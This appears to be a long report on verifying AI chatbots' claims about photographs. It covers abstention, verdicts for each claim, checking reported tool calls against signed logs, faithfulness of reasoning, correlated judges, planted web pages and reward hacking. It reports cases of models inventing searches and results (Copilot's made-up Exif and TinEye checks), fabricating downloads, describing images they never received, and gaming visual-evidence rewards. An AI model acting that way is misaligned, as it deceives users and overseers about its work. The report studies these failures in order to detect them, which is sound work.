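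which is 1 when $p$ is 50% and falls towards 0 as $p$ approaches 0% or 100%. SAFE-MR gives a verdict only if $s$ is at least 0.52 and $u$ is at most 0.38. The second condition means that $p$ has to be above about 93% or below about 7%. If $p$ is 97% but $s$ is 0.3, the system abstains, because a confident guess without adequate evidence is still a guess.

Part of the training teaches the system how $s$ should respond to changes in the evidence. Adding an irrelevant page should leave $s$ the same, while deleting the only decisive page should lower it, even though the caption is still false.

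Ni tested this on 600 posts, each with nine versions of the evidence. Some versions lacked important pages, and others had irrelevant, conflicting or misleading pages added. The systems ranked the cases by how ready they were to answer, then answered only the top 80%. A system that went by its confidence in the verdict was wrong in 13.8% of those cases, and SAFE-MR in 8.5%. Out of every 1,000 cases, the confidence method would get about 110 wrong and SAFE-MR 68, and each would leave 200 for a person. Without the training on sufficiency, SAFE-MR ranked the cases no better than the confidence method did.

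SAFE-MR was about 78% accurate over all the cases, so these figures mean it must have been wrong on roughly three-quarters of the fifth it ranked lowest. That is odd, because guessing between two labels would be wrong only half the time. The misleading evidence may have led the system to wrong verdicts in those cases, but the result needs repeating on evidence that is naturally incomplete.

Whether the evidence is sufficient is also partly a matter of judgment. GPT-5.6 proposed the labels used in training, and two people reviewed them. They agreed on 82% of the 600 cases they both reviewed. A system trained on these labels will reflect some of that disagreement.

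### When to abstain

Multimodal models answer some questions when they should abstain, and abstain on others that they should answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested ten models on questions where the picture, sound and text could contradict one another. When the contradiction made a question unanswerable, people abstained about 98% of the time and the models did so at most 82% of the time. Models also abstained on questions that people could nearly always answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that large models tend to answer wrongly when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient.

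Some systems let the model decide whether it has enough evidence for a verdict. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), an agent can answer "uncertain" after it has searched. Other systems build this decision into the procedure. The system in *MiniVer-V* (2026), which checks claims about short videos, adds pieces of evidence until they pass a threshold for sufficiency, and returns "insufficient" if it runs out of evidence first. This procedure is easier to audit because a developer can see which evidence the system had when it stopped, but it still depends on a good measure of sufficiency.

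In COVE, Llama 3 can answer "Unknown" in the last step, but the software then replaces that answer with the verdict it has given most often. This is reasonable in a test that accepts only two answers, but a tool for journalists that did the same would label captions accurate or inaccurate when the model had reached no verdict.

Too much caution can also cause errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines a system for checking written claims. Its software replaced a model's verdict with "not enough information" if the reply failed certain checks. Across ten models, these rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In 27 cases, the model's verdict contradicted its own reading of every passage. Basing the verdict on those readings would have given the right answer in 19 of the 27 cases.

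The system also sometimes failed to refute a claim because of its origin when a human fact-checker would have done so. This would be a serious fault in checking pictures, since an earlier copy is the most common reason to reject a caption. The model's instructions should therefore state explicitly that a reliably dated copy from 2013 refutes a caption that dates the picture to 2021.

How often a system should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. If a wrong verdict does 20 times as much harm as passing the case to a person, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. This works only if the system estimates that chance accurately, so the developer has to test its estimates on pictures with known answers. The developer also has to measure coverage, the share of cases the system answers, because a system that answers only one easy case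 in a hundred can have a perfect record.

### A verdict for each claim

A single verdict on a whole answer hides which parts are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about the cargo-plane picture: "This genuine photograph shows about 800 Afghans leaving Kabul aboard a C-17 in August 2021. The photographer wanted to show the chaos of the evacuation." A checker that had found the US Air Force's page could respond like this:

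| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph is genuine | The Air Force published it and names the photographer | Supported |
| The aircraft is a C-17 | The official caption confirms it | Supported |
| It dates from August 2021 | The picture was online in 2013 | Refuted |
| The passengers are Afghans leaving Kabul | The official caption identifies them as residents of Tacloban | Refuted |
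| There are about 800 people | The official caption gives "more than 670" | Not enough evidence |
| The photographer wanted to show chaos | No statement from the photographer | Not enough evidence |

If a user needs one overall verdict, the program can derive it from the rows. The answer is false if the evidence refutes any claim that matters to its meaning, and supported only if the evidence supports every such claim. Otherwise, the program should abstain. Here the errors about the date and the passengers are enough to make the answer false. An error in the number of passengers would not be enough, since the picture would still show the same event.

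Requiring support for every claim in a caption is a strict standard. If a program judges each of five claims correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right about 59% of the time. A separate verdict for each claim lets a user keep the claims the evidence supports.

An abstention is more useful if it specifies what is missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes an answer and a second approves it, returns it for revision or abstains. When the second model abstains, it has to identify the gap or contradiction. A person checking the flood photograph would know to look for the original record after reading "no page connects this picture with City A", but would have to start from the beginning after reading only "uncertain".

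## Checking the reasons and searches a model reports

Verifiers publish their working so that readers can repeat it. A fact check of the cargo-plane picture links to the Air Force's page, so anyone who doubts the verdict can compare the pictures. Chatbots also give reasons, such as the format of a number plate or a search they say they ran. Some of these reasons lead to real evidence, but others describe things that aren't in the picture or searches that never took place, and a reader can't tell which are which from the wording alone.

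### Expert reasons and model reasons

A reasoning chain is the list of clues and inferences that a person or model gives for an answer. *GeoRC* compares models' chains with 800 chains written by three expert GeoGuessr players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. The players' chains cover 500 Street View scenes. All three players wrote chains for 150 of the scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

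The instructions to players called for clues that a non-expert could check. A reader has to take "this is an Austria bollard" on trust. A better clue describes a short post with a vertical reflector and a black cap, and says that such posts stand in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. The reader can then look for the post in the picture, look up where it is used, and see that the clue fits several countries.

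To score a model's chain, a judge compares each of its points with the whole expert chain and gives a mark from 0 to 1 for how well the expert's points support it. The average mark is the precision. The judge then marks each of the expert's points against the model's chain, and that average is the recall. In one example, a model and an expert both placed a scene in the Philippines. Both mentioned a basketball hoop and coconut palms, but only the model mentioned motorcycles, and only the expert noted that the land was flat. The two averages were 36.4% and 40.6%, so

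$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.364\times0.406}{0.364+0.406}\approx0.384,$$

or 38.4 out of 100. Agreeing on the country earned no marks.

| Who wrote the chain | Right country | F1 for the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Expert players | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
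| Text model told the place but shown no picture | – | 18.1 |

The experts scored only 57 against one another because they pick different clues from the same scene, so 57 is roughly the practical maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the weakest of the three experts, but its reasons scored 13 points below the experts' average. GPT-4.1 had the highest score for reasons, though its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is within the margin of error. But it named the right country least often of the five commercial models. A good score for reasons is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

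The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. The researchers gave a text model the country and city and asked it to write clues for a picture it had not been given. Its precision was 27.9, higher than that of all four small open models, which had been given the picture. Clues typical of a country will often match a real scene by chance, so a plausible list is weak evidence that a model found the clues in the picture.

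### How the reasons go wrong

Models in the test tended to jump to a conclusion and then add clues to justify it. *GeoRC* sorts the resulting errors into four types.

| Error | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature tied to the wrong country | Gemini 2.5 Pro took a white roadside post with an orange reflector as proof of Germany; the scene was in Czechia | Looking up which other countries use such posts |
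| Invented detail | Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a factory in an Indian scene as a particular sugar plant in Egypt | Comparing the building with pictures of that plant |
| Tool never used | Gemini 2.5 Pro said a Google Maps search had confirmed a village in Ukraine; it had no tools | The log of tool calls |
| Irrelevant truth | Llama 3.2 noted that a blue sky with white clouds fits the climate of Victoria, Australia | Asking where else it would be true |

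The scene really was in Ukraine, so checking only the country would have missed the false claim about Google Maps. A reader who believed that claim would also have trusted the unconfirmed village name.

Models also overlook small details. Experts recognised the Nordic countries from distant snow poles, and Panama from yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge. Models may miss such details because they shrink pictures before processing them. When the researchers reduced one scene from 2,880 pixels wide to 256, Gemma 3 changed its guess from Vermont to the Cotswolds, in England, and cited a red traffic bollard where it had earlier cited a stop sign. People could still make out the sign in the small version. A checker should therefore crop details from the original file instead of relying on the whole picture at low resolution.

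### Grading reasons without an expert

The researchers tried several automatic judges on 225 chains that people had also graded. A text model that was given both chains but not the picture matched the human grades best, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.50 for another method that first had a multimodal model check each point against the picture, although this check should have helped to catch invented details.

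The method with the picture compared the two chains in a single request to save computing, while the text judge assessed one point at a time. That difference could explain part of the gap, so the result doesn't show that looking at the picture makes a judge worse. Both methods also needed an expert's chain, which isn't available in everyday use and would make the model's chain largely unnecessary if it were.

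The human grades are also incomplete, because graders compared the features and ignored the places attached to them. For example, "white outer lines typical of Africa" counted as agreeing with the same lines "typical of the Middle East". So the claim that the Czech post was German could get full marks if the expert had mentioned the post.

A checker without an expert chain can split each clue into a claim about the picture and a claim about the world. Software can test the first claim, such as "There is a white post with an orange reflector", against the picture. The second, such as "These posts are standard in Germany", needs a source. The source also has to cover neighbouring countries, because a post that is common in both Germany and Czechia doesn't help choose between them.

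### Copilot's invented report

Copilot gave the wrong location for a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, one of the Tow Center's ten, although the checks it reported looked like good practice. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Copilot reported extracting the Exif data, searching for the picture with Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, using Bellingcat's Shadow Finder, and looking through US Copyright Office records. It reported that this analysis "confirms the image was shot by John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

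A careful reader could have caught some of the made-up results, because the uploaded file was a screenshot with no Exif data, and Shadow Finder returns a band across many countries, which can't single out a cathedral. But a reader can't tell from the words "I searched TinEye" whether the search took place. Agreement on Moscow among several independent methods would have been strong evidence, but Copilot had made up the results, so their agreement wasn't evidence of the location.

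Such claims are more common when a tool fails. OpenAI tested its models with browsing tools that were switched off or returned errors, and o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time. GPT-5, which had been rewarded in training for admitting that it couldn't do a task, gave them 11% of the time. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't download a file, so it made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. Finding the expected file therefore doesn't prove that the agent downloaded it.

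### Comparing claims with the log

The remedy is to compare each claim about method with a log that the model can't edit. When a model uses a tool, it only requests the call. Another program runs the tool and returns the result, so that program can record what happened. To support Copilot's report, the log would have needed these entries:

| Claim | Entry needed in the log |
|---|---|
| Extracted Exif data | A metadata reader opened the uploaded file and returned the fields quoted |
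| Searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex | Three image searches, each with this picture as the query |
| Used Shadow Finder | A call with a date, a time, an object's height and its shadow's length |
| Checked copyright records | A query to the Copyright Office and the record it returned |

If a model says it ran a search that doesn't appear in a complete log, the claim is false. For example, if the log contains only a text search for "earthquake damaged building", then "I ran a reverse image search" is false, even though the model did search for something.

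*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that writes a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output. The system signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one. The model labels each claim in its answer as a tool result, an inference, information from an outside source, or a report that nothing was found. The system then compares the claims with the receipts in less than 15 milliseconds.

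Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 78.4% of invented sources. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers. The overall detection rate is less certain, because Basu gives 91% but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%. The test was easier than real use, because each invented call cited a receipt number that didn't exist. Copilot cited no receipt numbers, so software would first have to work out which tool each sentence referred to.

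A reader can check a model's reported searches against a log only if someone keeps the log and is willing to show it. A newsroom that runs its own search tools can record every call, but a person using a chatbot's website sees only what the company chooses to display. Without a log, the safest course is to treat a model's claim that it "searched TinEye" as unsupported and run the search again.

#### When the log is misleading

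A tool call that really happened can still be irrelevant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours found in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. The check therefore has to cover the tool's input and output as well as its name.

A tool's output can also mislead. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 matched. A model that repeated this figure as the archive's total would be wrong, but its answer would match the log.

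Jeffries gave three models 30 false answers of this general kind to check. With the incomplete tool output, the models accepted all the answers (90 verdicts out of 90). When the output included a statement of its limits, they rejected them all. A separate test used false answers that agents had actually written. Models that had the missing facts still accepted 61% of these when asked whether the answer was "supported", but none when asked whether it was "correct".

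An image search has similar limits. A tool built like the AIC CTU system, which collects up to 30 matches but keeps only nine pages, should report both numbers. It should also name the search engine and state whether it searched with the whole picture or a crop. A checker could then see whether GPT-5's "thorough reverse search" for the Reuters photograph from Gaza took place and, if so, whether it was, for example, only one query to one engine.

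Clearer wording fixed only some of the errors. In some of Jeffries's tests, the user asked for the number of a scanned page, which the tool's output didn't contain. Agents often gave the document's number or an identifier from a link instead of saying that the page number was missing. Even after the output labelled the numbers, 94% of answers had an error of this kind. Software should check such identifiers rather than leaving it to the model. A model could easily make a similar mistake in an image search by attaching the caption of one match to the thumbnail of another.

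Logs also create a privacy risk. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that they can retain sensitive material and recommends limits on access and storage. Saving a cryptographic hash instead of the photograph would prove which file the tool received, but nobody could repeat the search with it. A newsroom might keep the photograph for a published fact check and only the hash for everything else.

### Tying each clue to part of the picture

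When a model cites a visible clue, such as a post, a checker can require it to mark the region of the image, for example with a box. Software then crops that region from the original file and has a different model describe it, without mentioning the claimed place. If the description is "a tree trunk" instead of a post, the clue fails. When the model cites a fact about the world, it should supply a link, and the software should open the page and check that it contains the claim.

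Without this requirement, a model can describe a picture it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying them. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Their descriptions included number plates and locations, and read like descriptions of real pictures. OpenAI measured a much lower rate for GPT-5, 9%, when it removed the images from questions about charts. The two tests used different questions and different definitions of failure, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a good result from one kind of picture.

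A simple control is to ask for the clues again without the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that may not depend on the image. If the model lists the same red soil and concrete poles both times, it may not have found them by looking. Training can also help. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training cut the rate of invented descriptions from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong picture of the right kind, and the trained models sometimes declined to answer about valid pictures.

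Asking a model to mark a region catches invented features but not irrelevant ones. Grok could have drawn an accurate box around the "Venice Beach" shirt in the photograph from Valencia. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A crop of the woman's umbrella is accurate, but it is no reason to call the boy's umbrella red. The researchers built a system that tracks whose umbrella each crop shows. They then changed the question so that the same crop supported a different answer, and measured how much of the crop's influence moved to that answer. A score of 1 means all of it moved. Their system scored 0.65 and a comparable one 0.51, so even the better system often failed to shift the crop's full influence to the new answer.

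*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases in which a model's internal attention was on the right part of the picture but its text gave that part the wrong attribute. A correct box therefore doesn't prove that the description is correct, so the checker should have a second model read the crop.

### Whether a clue drove the answer

Even if every clue is real and relevant, the model may have reached its answer another way. It might have recognised the picture from its training data and cited the number plate afterwards. A checker couldn't tell this from a log or a box drawn around the plate.

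Researchers can test it indirectly by removing an object and asking again. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with about 5,300 pairs of pictures and eight open models. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities moved:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the original picture and $q_k$ its probability after the edit. If removing a number plate lowered "Spain" from 70% to 40% and raised "Portugal" from 30% to 60%, the shift would be 0.3. They then checked whether models mentioned an object more often when removing it caused a large shift.

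The relationship was weak, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.32. Models sometimes left out an object that had strongly affected the answer and mentioned one that had hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer tracked the shifts better than reasoning written before it, for every model on both datasets. So the step-by-step "thinking" a model displays may not be what produced its answer.

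A checker could cover each clue a model cites and ask again, as in the test with the sign, but the results can mislead. If a street scene has two Spanish number plates, covering one may not change the answer even if the model relied on them. The editing can also change an answer by itself. In a control test with one model reasoning step by step, the top answer changed for 13.8% of pictures when the editor removed an object, and for 8.0% when it processed the picture without removing anything. It therefore makes sense to also cover an unrelated patch of the picture and compare the two effects.

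More convincing reasons are not always more faithful. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), training models on written explanations raised the share of their reasons that matched the picture from 61.5% to 79.3%. But the models' score for sensitivity to changes in the evidence those reasons cited fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. A model can also state a fact correctly and then use a different one, as in *Faithful-MR1* (2026), where a model reads an angle as 55° and then calculates with 125°. Software can catch such errors by comparing the values in the clues with those in the conclusion.

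Many checks don't depend on whether the model actually used the clue it cites. If a ridgeline in the picture matches satellite imagery of the claimed spot, the place is confirmed even if the model cited the ridgeline only after choosing its answer. Mike Caulfield, a researcher who studies online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that a model's reasoning is "very often just a first draft", useful when it provides a clue that someone can verify. But if nobody can confirm the place independently, the model's account of how it reached its answer is not enough evidence, and the checker should abstain.

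## Running the checks at scale

Each check described so far tests one kind of claim. A company running a chatbot would have to apply them to thousands of answers a day, so it needs to decide which to run first and what to do when an answer fails one.

### One procedure

The following sequence is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. The software saves the answer, the picture and the log of tool calls, then splits the answer into separate claims.
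2. It runs the cheap, exact checks. It compares claims about method with the log, validates any signed record, runs a watermark detector, and compares the picture's hash with those of pictures it has already checked.
3. It searches for earlier copies, confirms that each match is the same picture, and reads the dated pages.
4. If a claim about place or date is still open, it estimates the location or works out the range of possible dates.
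5. It gives each claim a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough evidence.
6. It acts on the verdicts.

The order saves money because each step deals only with what the earlier ones left open. If a dated copy shows that "August 2021" is wrong, nobody needs to measure shadows. Step 2 can also include a search for published fact checks. Google's *3 new ways to check images and sources online* announced a test version of an image search over existing fact checks, which approved fact-checkers could connect to their own software.

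The last step could follow rules like these:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Evidence supports every claim that matters | Release the answer with links to the evidence |
| Evidence is missing for a claim that matters | Soften the answer by marking that claim as unconfirmed |
| Evidence refutes a claim that matters | Withhold the claim and show the evidence against it |
| Good sources conflict, or a mistake could do serious harm | Send the case to a person |

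In Full Fact's trial, for example, ChatGPT placed footage of the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv and cited N12, an Israeli outlet. If the log showed that the model hadn't opened any N12 page, the software would mark the claim as unsupported and search with a frame from the footage. If that search found nothing, a location estimate that placed the footage in Scotland would be a good reason to hold back "Tel Aviv" until a person had compared the street with map imagery, but it would not be enough to publish "Glasgow" as confirmed.

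Even the exact checks can go wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. The denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, and five cases don't give an error rate, but they are a reason to have a person review a detection before software publicly labels a photograph as fake.

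Running the detector through a chatbot adds another source of error. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini repeatedly about an image the White House had posted. At first the answer was that Google's tools had altered the image, but in the third test it was that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes similar contradictions about a single video file and suspects that Gemini mixes up results within a chat. Software that calls the detector directly should submit one file at a time and save the raw result.

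### How many flags are right

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers about pictures, and 5% of them are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,750 | 8,750 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 90,250 | 91,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The check classifies 94% of answers correctly, but only 46% of the answers it flags are wrong. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces thousands of false alarms. Withholding every flagged answer would suppress more right answers than wrong ones.

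If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that the check catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{re}{re+f(1-e)}.$$

Catching every error would raise the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong only from 46% to 51%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would instead raise it to 81%, so a developer whose reviewers are overloaded should usually work on false alarms first.

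The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how often the answers are wrong. In the Tow Center test, 95% of the answers failed to give the right place, date and photographer. At that error rate, more than 99% of the same check's flags would be right. A developer therefore can't apply a figure measured on difficult questions to everyday use.

About 1.1% of the unflagged answers are still wrong. To estimate this rate, a person has to check a random sample of unflagged answers. A sample of 500 would contain only about five errors, so a precise estimate would need thousands of answers.

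A slower check of the flagged answers can reduce false alarms. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real errors among the 8,750 flagged answers and only 10% of the false alarms. That leaves 4,075 flags, of which 88% are right, but the number of missed errors rises from 1,000 to 1,400.

### What the checks cost

The table shows the cost of checking 100,000 answers at the prices Ullrich and Drchal report, if each answer needs one image search and one model request.

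| Setup | Cost per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Free scraper | $0.016 | $1,600 |
| Paid scraping of nine pages | $0.070 | $7,000 |
| Paid scraping of 30 pages | $0.196 | $19,600 |

The model price is a batch rate, for jobs that can wait. A checker would cost more if it had to respond while the user waited or if it made a separate request for each claim.

Reviewers would still cost much more than the software. If a reviewer takes ten minutes per flag and costs $30 an hour, reviewing 8,750 flags would take 1,458 hours and cost $43,750. False alarms would account for $23,750 of that, so reducing them could save more than switching to a free scraper.

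Ten minutes is also optimistic for some cases. Cao and colleagues report that fact-checkers used consultation for 16.8% of the test claims in the AVerImaTeC contest, and replies can take days. Fact-checking organisations have little spare capacity for this work. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide, about 4% fewer than the previous June, and reports that more than a third cut staff last year.

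Saving search results would reduce the software bill, because many users ask about the same picture. If the 100,000 answers concerned 20,000 pictures, searching once for each picture would cut the cost with nine scraped pages from $7,000 to $2,440. The software would need to repeat the searches occasionally, since a fact check may appear the day after a search.

### When two checks make the same mistake

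A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of 5,000 wrong answers, and the software flags an answer if either check finds an error. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the wrong answers, or 200. If they always miss the same answers, 1,000 will get through, as many as with one check.

Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

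$$0.2^2+\rho\times0.2\times0.8=0.04+0.16\rho.$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations in models that judged which of two text responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, about 13% of the errors in the example, or roughly 650, would get past both checks. The judges didn't examine pictures, so the errors of photo checks could be more or less correlated.

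The same paper estimates how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

By this measure, the three models are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies may not help much, since pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs of Gemini models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same dataset, a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

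*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A stronger model can therefore miss errors when it checks a weaker one.

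A different kind of automatic judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and specialised decision models tended to be wrong in the same places, so combining them in stages gained little.

Combining checks that use different kinds of evidence is more promising. A shadow calculation and an image search rarely fail for the same reason, whereas two models that read the same search results will both miss a page that the search engine never indexed. A developer can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by running them on pictures with known answers. If each check misses 100 of 500 errors, independent checks should have about 20 misses in common. If the two checks have 60 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

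Independent checks also tend to raise separate false alarms. If each of two checks wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, together they will flag 9.75%, and only about a third of all flags will be right. The software could instead withhold an answer only if both checks flag it, and soften the answer if only one does.

### Breaking news

In the first hours after an event, a genuine new picture has no earlier copy and no published fact check. Image search can still expose recycled pictures, such as the cargo-plane photograph, but it can't confirm that a new picture matches its caption. Comparing the picture with map imagery becomes more valuable, because map imagery of the place usually exists already.

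Suppose 30% of answers about a breaking story are wrong, and the check now catches only 40% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, it will catch 120 errors and miss 180. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, 845 answers will go unflagged, and 21% of them will be wrong, compared with 1.1% in the earlier example. Labeling an unflagged answer "verified" would therefore be misleading.

Recent events can be easier to check than older ones. HUMANE, which won the AVerImaTeC contest, scored 0.73 on the newest claims and 0.53 on the older ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. But fact-checkers had already investigated all of those claims, and in the first hour after an event the necessary evidence may not exist.

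The safest answer at that stage gives a time, such as "No earlier copy found as of 14:00". The software can then repeat the search after an hour and again the next day, and correct the answer if it finds an earlier copy. It should recheck the whole answer each time. After Full Fact published one article, Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor of New York.

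### Planted pages

A checker that trusts web pages gives people a reason to plant false ones. Tech Policy Press points out that the websites, documents and public records that fact-checkers rely on can now be faked, and so can a voice on the phone.

A single backdated page could do more damage than many copies of a false caption. Suppose somebody wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police violence taken yesterday. They post it on a new website with a false 2019 date and a caption placing it in another country. A program that accepts any earlier copy as proof would then reject the true caption.

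Software that estimates a page's date from the page itself can be misled, because the publisher controls what the page contains. A safer rule is to refute a caption only with a date recorded by someone other than the publisher, such as a capture in a web archive, a signed timestamp or an entry in a news agency's archive. A person who creates a page today can't add a 2019 capture of it to an archive without access to the archive's records. If the only early date comes from an unfamiliar site, the software should send the case to a person.

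Nobody seems to have measured how often such attacks would succeed against photo checkers. The closest evidence comes from Full Fact's tests of Google Lens, in which AI summaries repeated false captions from social media. Those captions were probably not written to fool Lens, so deliberate attacks might succeed more often.

### Using the checks to train a model

A developer can also use these checks while training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to satisfy the check without becoming more accurate, which is called reward hacking.

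Suppose a check catches 4,000 of a model's 5,000 errors. Training then removes 90% of the errors that the check catches but doubles the number it misses. The model now makes 400 + 2,000 = 2,400 errors. Its errors have fallen by 52%, but correct flags have fallen by 90%, so the fall in flags overstates the improvement. The check now catches only 17% of the remaining errors.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. As the smallest model's reward rose, the quality of its answers fell, and a larger model classified 42.6% of them as reward hacking. Comparing answers with reference answers reduced that share to 25.5%.

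With a keyword check for visual evidence added, reward hacking rose again, to 27.7%. It also rose in the three larger models. A model could pass this check by mentioning objects without using them to reach its answer. In a separate test on charts, adding a check in which a multimodal model judged the visual evidence lowered reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that visual checks help only when they are reliable. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks as well as different checks. The model that judged the evidence during the chart training also seems to have graded the results, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that model rates highly.

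#### Geolocation models

Researchers already train geolocation models with rewards that resemble these checks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition through Reasoning*, describe GLOBE, which they trained on 33,000 photographs with three rewards. One concerns whether a picture contains enough information to locate it. Another gives partial credit for the right country and full credit for the right city. The third checks the objects that the model names in its explanation:

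$$R_{\text{vis}}=\frac{\text{named objects that match}}{\text{all named objects}}.$$

An object the model names counts as a match if image-analysis software finds it in the picture or if it appears in a reference explanation. If the model names a road, a tree, a church and a tram, and three of them match, it scores 0.75. It could raise its score by naming only roads and trees, which are in many pictures but do little to identify the location.

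Training raised the model's accuracy at naming the right city for a photograph from 37.2% to 53.2%. Without the reward for matching objects, accuracy was 51.7%, so that reward seems to have helped a little. But these figures don't show whether the model had started to choose safe, uninformative clues, because they measure only whether the city was right.

*Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the distance between the model's answer and the true coordinates. A persuasive explanation can't raise this reward, although a model can still get the place right for bad reasons. *REVERSE* (2026) also rewards the search process, with a fixed amount for each valid text query. It caps the total so the model can't keep gaining by repeating searches, but a valid query can still be useless.

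The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such training commonly leads models to guess from language without using the picture and to reason from invented visual details. The checks are supposed to catch these errors. A developer who trains against some checks should therefore keep other checks and a set of test pictures out of training, and have people grade a sample of answers.

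The same problem can arise without training if software has a model rewrite a failed answer until it passes. If every draft is wrong and each has an independent 20% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of three drafts passes is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. The software should limit retries and reject rewrites that add no new evidence.

### Tools that journalists already use

Some existing tools combine several of these checks for one person looking at one picture. Google DeepMind's Backstory, which uses Gemini, is the closest to the full procedure. According to Sud and Bregler (2025) in *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory*, the user supplies an image and a question, and Backstory looks for signs of AI generation and editing, finds where and when the image has been online, and writes a report. They give no error rates.

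Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*, updated in June 2026, still limits access to working journalists and verification professionals who have a company email address. This may make it harder for people to practise getting fakes past Backstory, but it also makes independent testing harder.

The InVID-WeVerify browser plugin takes a simpler approach. It extracts still frames from videos, runs reverse image searches on them, reads metadata and magnifies details, but the investigator must still decide what the evidence means. Citizen Evidence Lab recommends the plugin to all open-source investigators.

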